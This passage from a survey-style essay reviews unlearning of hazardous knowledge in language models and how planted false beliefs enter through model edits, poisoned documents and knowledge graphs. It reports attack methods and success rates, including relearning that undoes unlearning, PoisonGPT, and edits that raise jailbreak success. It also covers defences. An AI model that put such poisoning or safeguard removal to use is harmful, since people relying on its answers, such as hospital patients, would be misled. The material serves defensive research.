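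*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers make the model unlearn a "forget set" of papers and documents on the hazardous subject, and use a "retain set" of ordinary Wikipedia text to protect its general knowledge. They then look for a low score on WMDP and an unchanged score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

Li and colleagues also introduced a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. RMU picks a random direction u and a scale c. For each token t in the forget set, it adjusts the weights to reduce

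‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

where h(t) is the model's hidden state at one layer. A second term penalises changes to the hidden states for ordinary text. After training, a passage on a hazardous subject produces roughly the same meaningless state whatever it contains, so later layers have little to work with. RMU doesn't look for individual facts, and it never specifies which ones should go.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested RMU on Llama 3.1 8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. RMU lowered the model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the score expected from guessing. The model's MMLU score also fell, from 65.1% to 52.8%.

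### Does the knowledge come back?

A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge is gone, that the model can no longer retrieve it, or that the model has stopped working. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tried to distinguish these cases. They compared 12 methods on the hazardous subject, related subjects that the model should still know, and general text. For WMDP, the related material was MMLU's questions on virology, college biology and computer security. They then gave the unlearned models a fixed amount of further training and measured how much hazardous knowledge returned.

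The table shows results for five of the methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns give the loss of accuracy as a percentage of the original score.

| Method | Loss on hazardous questions | Loss on neighbouring subjects | Accuracy regained on hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 27.4 points |
| Adaptive-RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | at most 1.2 points |
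| LoKU+FILA | 58.9% | 59.0% | at most 1.2 points |
| RSV | −0.5% | 0.0% | at most 0.6 points |

Gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, seems to resist relearning because it damaged the model's handling of general text so badly that there was little left to recover. RSV had removed no knowledge, so there was none to regain. RMU affected its target more than the neighbouring subjects, but its effect was largely reversible. The model also lost over a quarter of its accuracy on virology and related subjects, which would make it a poor choice for a hospital.

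The evaluation also looks inside the model. For each weight θᵢ, it measures how sensitive the model's error L is to that weight on a given kind of text:

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)².

It then compares these sensitivities before and after unlearning. RMU changed them by 7.05% on hazardous text, 6.04% on text about useful neighbouring subjects and 0.24% on general text, so it barely separated the hazardous subject from its neighbours. The results also varied by model. RMU had almost no effect on the larger Qwen3 32B, and on Zephyr 7B it changed sensitivities on neighbouring text at least as much as on hazardous text. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a change in sensitivity does not prove that knowledge has been removed.

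In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences against relearning on WMDP's biology questions. None withstood standard further training once the team varied the training settings. The score with RMU rose from 25.9% to more than 60%, and scores with the other defences ended up at a similar level.

However, the unmodified Llama model scored only 48.2% on the same questions, so higher scores suggest that the extra training taught the models something new as well as restoring what they had lost. Xiao and colleagues used a test that separates these effects. They made a model unlearn a set of material, retrained it on part of that material, and asked about facts in the rest, which shared as little information as possible with the retraining part. Retraining still raised RMU's score on the cybersecurity questions from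 28.7% to 54.6%, recovering about nine-tenths of the loss. On biology, it recovered about six-tenths. Most of this knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that training an unlearned model on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally restore the removed knowledge. A hospital that trained such a model to write discharge letters might bring back hazardous knowledge the supplier had removed, and would have no reason to check for it.

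### Defences reported in 2026

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why relearning is so easy. A model's internal states vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly changes the states along the dominant directions, which many pieces of text share, so training on almost any related text pushes them back. Under simplifying assumptions, the fraction of a change that returns after T training steps is about

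1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the amount of variation along that direction and c is a constant. If 95% of a change returns along one direction, only about 3% returns along a direction with a hundredth of the variation.

The method therefore removes the dominant directions before calculating what to unlearn, which pushes the changes into the weaker directions. The best version combines this with two other techniques. The table compares that version with RMU on Llama 3.1 8B.

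| Method and subject | After unlearning | After further training | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, cybersecurity | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Best new version, cybersecurity | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| RMU, biology | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| Best new version, biology | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

This is a large improvement, and the new version left general knowledge almost intact. However, most of the tests used one kind of retraining with a limited budget. Xiao and colleagues also leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) for future work.

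Rosati and colleagues tried to make further training fail. Their method, SpecDef, magnifies parts of some weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's answers stay the same, but its weights become so sensitive that ordinary training breaks the model before it relearns anything. General test scores changed by about one percentage point at most. But the team also proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can overcome SpecDef and a broad class of other defences that slow training, and that the effort required grows only linearly with the size of the model. They recommend such methods for preventing accidental misuse but not for stopping a determined attacker.

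A defence from November 2026 has similar limits. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents BECON, which changes the model so that each step of harmful training achieves little. The researchers added it to negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make the forgotten text less likely. After three rounds of relearning, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone and stayed at 26% with BECON. With more relearning data, it reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON. In a separate test of training on harmful instructions, BECON protected well against short attacks but hardly at all against the longest, after which 52.5% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 54.9% and 55.8% for two older defences. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful training but does not prevent it.

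How much relearning attacks matter depends on who holds the weights. If a developer keeps them on its own servers and doesn't let customers train the model, outsiders cannot run such an attack. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them, so a defence that only delays attackers must delay them for as long as the knowledge is dangerous.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

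Developers can instead filter hazardous documents out of the training data, so that the model has less to unlearn. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this as a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download.

Rosati and colleagues tested relearning on one of its strongly filtered models. At the settings where relearning was fastest, the filtered model needed about five times as much further training as the RMU model to pass 60% on the biology questions. At a gentler setting, it had reached only 47.6% when the test ended. Filtering was the most resistant of the earlier approaches, but it did not stop relearning. The comparison is loose because the filtered model came from a different family and started at 40.8%, well above the unlearned models. Some of those initial correct answers may come from general biology, which the filter is supposed to leave in.

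Filtering happens before training, so it can't fix an existing model. If experts later identify a new hazard, the developer has to retrain from scratch or fall back on unlearning. Someone also has to separate dangerous documents from useful ones before anyone knows who will use the model. For example, a filter has to either keep a page on deadly drug interactions for both pharmacists and poisoners or remove it for both.

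Limited memory language models (LMLMs) keep such facts in a database instead of discarding them. Feldman and colleagues argue that this allows clean unlearning later, because a person can delete the entries.

### Deleting entries from an LMLM's database

Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns about fictional authors and then must forget some of them. They deleted the relevant database entries without further training. TOFU compares the resulting model with one that never saw the forgotten authors, using a statistical test of how each rates true and false answers. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference. The LMLM passed and kept its general abilities and its knowledge of the other authors, while NPO damaged what it was supposed to keep. But two models can differ in ways this test doesn't detect.

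Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined deletion more closely in July 2026. They asked the same questions under three conditions:

1. The database was complete, and the model could search it.
2. They had deleted the fact, including versions under other names, and the model could still search the rest.
3. They had deleted the fact and turned off the search, so the model had only its weights.

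A correct answer in the third condition means the weights still supply the fact. A correct answer in the second condition but not the third means the search brought it back. The audit covered 12,228 deletions, but many involved the same fact because the researchers asked about each fact in up to six ways.

Raeesi and Roed used the database that Zhao and colleagues had released and built 12 small ones about countries, politicians and sports, in four designs. The model recalled the deleted answer from its weights in only 0.11% of cases (about 13). It recovered far more deleted answers through a database.

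| Database | Answered before deletion | Answered after deletion | After as a share of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released LMLM database | about 46% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Plain facts only | about 33% | 3.7% | 11% |
| Similar facts with different answers added | about 46% | 7.2% | 16% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% | 19% |
| Other facts with the same answer added | about 33% | 13.6% | 41% |

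In the worst case, the model still answered 13.6% of questions correctly after deletion, about two-fifths of the 33% it could answer with a complete database. For example, after the triple (United States, capital, Washington, D.C.) was deleted, the database still held (Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C.). The search returned this entry, and the model answered "Washington, D.C."

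The leak was probably worse because the audit's program was set to return the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query. A program that returned nothing in those cases might leak less, and Raeesi and Roed suggest varying the similarity threshold in future tests.

The 0.11% figure measures how often the model produced a deleted fact under settings that encouraged lookups, not the most that someone could extract. The audit did not try to extract facts by further training, and on T-REx, an LMLM of the same size could still recall or guess many answers with its database off. The audit covered one model with 382 million parameters and small, harmless facts such as capitals and sports, so it does not show how deletion would work for hazardous knowledge.

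Raeesi and Roed propose two improvements. A program could also delete every entry whose meaning is close to the target's, or it could store each fact once and make alternative wordings point to that record. The second would also help with corrections, since the hospital would have only one entry to change. Neither would satisfy contraction. The facts that Camila is married to Xavier and that Xavier is Wyatt's father don't resemble the fact that Wyatt is her child, but together they imply it. A program needs rules or recorded justifications to find such facts, which a truth maintenance system has and an LMLM's database lacks.

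### Knowledge that returns through the input

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect removal would not be enough. If a developer retrained a model from scratch without any hazardous text, a user could still paste the missing material into a prompt, and the model would behave as if it had been trained on it. They call this "ununlearning" and conclude that developers will also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

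The argument gets stronger as models improve, because a more capable model may need only a few background facts where a weaker one would need the whole answer. It applies to all three approaches in this comparison. For example, deleting an entry from a hospital's database does not take the information away from a user who already has the leaflet.

Not every user has the missing information, though, and an external store can limit what each user retrieves, whereas the same weights serve everyone. A hospital could let pharmacists retrieve the full list of dangerous drug interactions while withholding it from visitors using its public chatbot. The hospital would not have to delete anything, which is important because much hazardous knowledge is also useful. Xiao and colleagues likewise recommend access controls in high-risk settings, alongside unlearning and independent audits.

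The hospital could also let the assistant retrieve interactions only for the drugs on a patient's chart. The assistant could then check P's prescription but not search the whole database for the deadliest combination. Staff could review the log for people who look up an unusual number of drugs.

These controls protect only the hospital's copy of the information, and an attacker may find the same facts on the web. A user can also combine two permitted entries to infer a forbidden one. The controls do not restrict facts that remain in the weights, so they suit an LMLM better than ordinary retrieval, where the network has usually memorised much of the same material.

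For knowledge in the weights, a supplier can add a similar control when the model runs. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, describe GUARD-IT, which leaves the weights alone and keeps a small library of directions that represent forbidden subjects. It works as follows:

1. A separate program compares each question with the subjects in the library. If none is similar enough, the model answers normally.
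2. If one matches, GUARD-IT takes its direction and subtracts the part that it shares with knowledge the model should keep.
3. It turns the model's hidden state away from the resulting direction without changing the state's length.

On TOFU, GUARD-IT scored 0.68 for forgetting, where higher is better. A version that used the same check but only instructed the model to refuse scored 0.13, because the instruction left the forgotten answer almost as likely as before. Staff can inspect or reverse each request much more easily than an edit to the weights. But the knowledge remains in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them could run the model without the library. Turani and colleagues therefore intend GUARD-IT for models that stay on a supplier's servers.

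### Facts and skills

Deletion works best when the dangerous item is a single fact that few other facts imply, such as a password or a patient's diagnosis. Ataee and Triantafillou treat the TOFU benchmark mostly as a test of removing particular data, and the WMDP benchmark as a test of removing a broader ability. On TOFU, most of the methods they tested barely changed the network internally. Removing facts about a few invented authors may require no more than that, so success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove hazardous skills.

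An LMLM's database holds only specific facts. Skills such as planning an experiment or finding a flaw in software stay in the weights with the rest of the model's general knowledge, so deleting a database entry can't remove them.

The hospital could still make a skill less dangerous by withholding the facts that the skill depends on. An assistant that can reason about drugs but can't look up which ones interact would be less help to a poisoner, provided that its weights don't contain the answer and the user can't supply it. This works less well in computer security, where the skill is largely analysing code that the user provides. To prevent such use, a supplier has to either weaken the skill itself, which requires changing the weights or the training, or control who may use the model and for what.

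## Who can plant a false belief?

Access controls can limit who reads the facts about drugs D and B, but the hospital also has to control who can change them. Any method that lets a pharmacist replace a false belief with a true one also lets an attacker do the reverse. For example, someone who profits from selling D could restore belief 1 after the pharmacist corrects it.

### Who has access

To change an explicit knowledge base, an attacker needs permission to write to it or influence over a source it copies from. Anyone can edit most of Wikidata, while a hospital might let only its pharmacists change facts about drugs. But if the hospital automatically imports manufacturers' leaflets, those manufacturers can in effect write to its knowledge base too.

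An attacker needs the weights to edit a network directly. If a supplier keeps them on its own servers, only its staff or an intruder can change them. If the weights are public, anyone can download them and release an altered version, though other people must choose to use it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, an edited open model that its makers put on a public model hub as a demonstration.

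People without access to a model's weights can influence them through the training text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises a test by Alber and colleagues in which 0.001% of a model's training text consisted of false medical statements. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. A hybrid system can be attacked through either its knowledge store or its neural network.

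### Harmful edits to open models

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used ordinary editing methods to insert falsehoods such as "vaccines contain microchips". After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B gave the false answer to 90% of questions on everyday subjects, up from 1%, and to 52% on specialist subjects such as medicine, up from 2%. A claim about D and B would fall under specialist subjects, but that offers little protection, because one version of Mistral 7B gave the false answer about equally often on both kinds of subject.

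A single edit barely affected general ability. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama's score went from 62.4% to 61.1% after a harmful edit and to 59.9% after an edit that corrected a real mistake, so a general benchmark can't distinguish a harmful edit from a correction. But inserting one biased sentence about gender also made Llama's answers about race and religion more biased.

In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) also found that general benchmark scores barely changed, but only 41.7% of the unrelated answers in their locality test stayed the same after ROME edits to Llama 3 8B. A hospital would therefore be more likely to notice an edit by comparing many specific answers with the original model's than by running a general benchmark.

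Harmful edits, like corrections, are hard to spread through a network, which limits their effect. After Mao and colleagues used ROME to plant false facts in Llama, the model recalled every planted fact in a set of multi-step questions, but reached the final answer that followed from those facts only 21.0% of the time, compared with 15.6% before the edits. When they put the falsehoods in the prompt instead, as a poisoned store would, the figure was 30.1%. The gap was larger on Qwen2.5 7B, with 18.3% for ROME and 46.5% for the prompt.

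Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, tested 1,025 false biomedical claims and needed to change only 1.1% of a model's weights. In several contexts, GPT-J then described nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. The edits did not change how well the model predicted ordinary text. In another test, false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam changed 36.0% of Llama 3 8B's answers.

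Editing also made Llama 3 easier to jailbreak, raising the success rate of jailbreaks from 2% to 58% on a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Han and colleagues warn that an edit to a base model can carry over into versions that other people fine-tune from it. A hospital using one of those versions could therefore inherit a planted belief without knowing about the base model.

### Poisoned documents

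An attacker can plant a false belief by controlling a small part of a document store, because the model reads only the few passages that the search returns. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one false passage per question and gave Llama 3 8B the five highest-ranked passages. The model endorsed the false answer to 35 of 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia, and to 42 of 100 from Natural Questions, which come from real web searches. According to *CamoDocs* (2026), the HotpotQA store contains 5,233,329 documents, so 100 planted passages make up about 0.002% of it.

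Many studies count an attack as successful if the answer contains the false claim. That measure counts 60 of the HotpotQA answers as successful attacks, including some that mentioned the claim only to reject it.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) tested a store of UK building regulations. With five planted passages per question, the system gave the attacker's value instead of the correct one for 33 of 150 questions. The attack succeeded less often than on HotpotQA, even though it added roughly 375 passages at a time to a store of only 850.

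False amendments were harder to resist. In a small test of three, all 18 answers gave the false value as the current rule. Many also gave the true value but described it as out of date, so the automatic scoring marked those answers correct. A forged safety notice could mislead a hospital assistant in the same way.

### Poisoned knowledge graphs

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, studied an attacker who can add triples to a graph but cannot delete any or see the language model. They added at most 20 triples per question, or roughly 0.5%, to graphs that averaged about 4,200 triples. The table shows the effect on four systems, using questions from the WebQSP dataset.

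| System | First answer correct: before | After | Full set of answers exactly right: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 79.6% | 48.5% | 45.8% | 8.9% |
| SubgraphRAG | 76.7% | 66.2% | 51.3% | 27.5% |
| GCR | 78.5% | 69.1% | 44.3% | 34.5% |
| G-retriever | 64.5% | 59.6% | 31.9% | 25.9% |

The figures in the last column fell further partly because systems often listed false answers alongside true ones. Adding the same number of random triples did little harm. RoG's performance may have dropped most because it relies on one specialised model throughout, whereas GCR uses a general-purpose model to choose the final answer.

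Some systems use a language model to build the graph from text, so an attacker can corrupt the graph by editing that text. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can change a few words in a trusted source, such as a Wikipedia page. Changing 48 of 94,496 words produced the attacker's chosen answer in 93.1% of targeted cases. In a separate attack meant to cause general damage, changing 60 of 134,072 words cut accuracy from 95% to 50%.

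These results don't show that graphs are easier to poison than documents. Yingyan He attacked both parts of the same system and succeeded on 22 questions through the graph and 33 through the text. The difference was not statistically significant at the study's own threshold.

### A planted fact in a truth maintenance system

Suppose an attacker enters "D does not interact with B" in the hospital's truth maintenance system as a premise, with empty IN and OUT lists. The safety notice can't defeat this premise as it can the old leaflet's claim, because the notice has no OUT list entry to trigger. Belief 1 becomes IN, then "P may take D" and the approval of P's plan. The same happens for every other patient whose only medicine is B.

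The program checks whether each fact has valid support but not whether it is true, so it propagates a false statement as reliably as a correction. It will keep both of the statements about D and B unless someone has recorded that they conflict.

The same records help with the repair. Once the pharmacist removes the planted premise, the approvals that rested only on it go OUT. *MemTX* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents' memories. It revokes beliefs derived from a withdrawn record, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and logs any action it can't reverse. Like Doyle's system, it can't repair a conclusion whose origin nobody recorded. Withdrawing P's approval also wouldn't help if she had already taken D.

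A system can also check justifications before it acts. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes defences that block an action if its justification traces back to an untrusted source. For instance, the hospital could reject any discharge plan that depends on a drug fact from outside the pharmacy.

### Defences for stores

One defence is to admit only approved documents. Yingyan He tested a filter that compares each document with a list of approved files and their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature would also show who approved the file. The table compares this filter with a second program that checks each answer against its cited evidence and withholds any it can't confirm.

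| Defence | Attacker's answer given | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Approved documents only | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Answer checker only | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

Using both defences stopped every attack but made the system nearly useless. The document filter alone worked much better, although a different setting lowered accuracy on clean questions by 32 percentage points. The filter can't check whether an approved document is true, so it would have admitted the old leaflet. It also missed some planted claims because they had already entered the graph's descriptions of things and relations, which carried no record of their source.

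Another defence is to require agreement between sources. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduces RobustRAG, which has the model answer separately from different groups of passages and then combines the answers. A few planted passages can affect only a few groups. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version. With one planted passage, it cut endorsements of the false answer on Natural Questions from 42 to 20 out of 100, but it hardly helped on HotpotQA. Agreement offers little protection when one attacker wrote most of the passages. With five planted passages, the model still endorsed the false answer in 57% of clearly judged cases on Natural Questions and 71% on HotpotQA.

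TrustRAG, which filters passages and then resolves conflicts between the rest, did better. Endorsements fell to 7 and 11 out of 100 with one planted passage, and stayed low with five, at about 3% and 10% of clearly judged cases. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsements on HotpotQA from 35 to 61.

A system can also give more weight to sources it considers reliable, as a hospital might trust a national regulator over a manufacturer. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) reports that its version of this approach generally outperformed other defences. It typically worked less well when the planted passage ranked first than when it ranked tenth, so an attacker who controls a highly trusted source remains a threat.

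Filters that examine the passages themselves can also perform well in tests. *GuardRAG* (2026) kept average attack success between 0.8% and 8.0% on three datasets while removing at most 10% of the genuine evidence. But *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that defences that seem to work routinely fail once attackers adapt to them.

### Checks on weights

A hospital can compare the hash of a downloaded model with the one its developer published. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since its release, but not that the model was free of planted beliefs to begin with.

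Without a trusted copy of the model for comparison, the hospital has to look for signs of editing. Mao and colleagues trained classifiers that detected ROME and MEMIT edits accurately, but such classifiers work poorly on editing methods they weren't trained on. Mao and colleagues also consider weight edits hard to undo without the original model, although Youssef and colleagues often reversed single ROME edits without it.

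The hospital can also check a model's answers against a separate knowledge base. Alber and colleagues used a biomedical knowledge graph this way and caught 91.9% of harmful answers. Of the answers they flagged, 81.3% were harmful. The check protects patients only if the attacker hasn't also corrupted the graph.

Planted training text is harder to remove. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that even retraining from scratch fails if some of the planted data remains unidentified. Unlearning may also fail. In *MUBox* (2025), how well it repaired an image classifier varied greatly with the type of attack.

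### Is a store easier to attack but easier to repair?

The experiments show that a tiny change to a store can be enough to plant a false belief, but they do not compare stores and weights under equal conditions. The claim that stores are easier to attack than weights is convincing for systems that read the open web or a public graph. It is weaker for a hospital store with three authorised editors, which may be safer than an open model that has passed through several developers.

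The argument that knowledge bases are easier to repair than networks rests mainly on their design, which lets a pharmacist delete one planted entry and keep every other correction. The hospital can reload an earlier copy of a network's weights, but this discards any later corrections and doesn't help if the falsehood was there from the start.

Few studies measure repair directly. In *memorywire* (2026), researchers planted 30 false entries in an AI agent's memory and compared seven ways of recovering. Methods scored higher for removing the planted entries, keeping useful ones and preventing the falsehoods from returning, so doing nothing and wiping the memory both scored zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64 out of 1. Scanning the content scored 0.036, partly because the scanners looked for hidden instructions and leaked secrets rather than plausible false facts.

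Other evidence suggests that many systems don't use this advantage. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a study of five memory systems, none of which always enforced the withdrawal of a record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 that offered any way to roll back changes and none that reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required.

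Someone has to notice that an answer is wrong before anything can be repaired. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a button for users to report a bad answer. A program then searches the store for the passages responsible. But users may not know when to press the button. In Yingyan He's tests, the system's wrong answers were as confident as its right ones.
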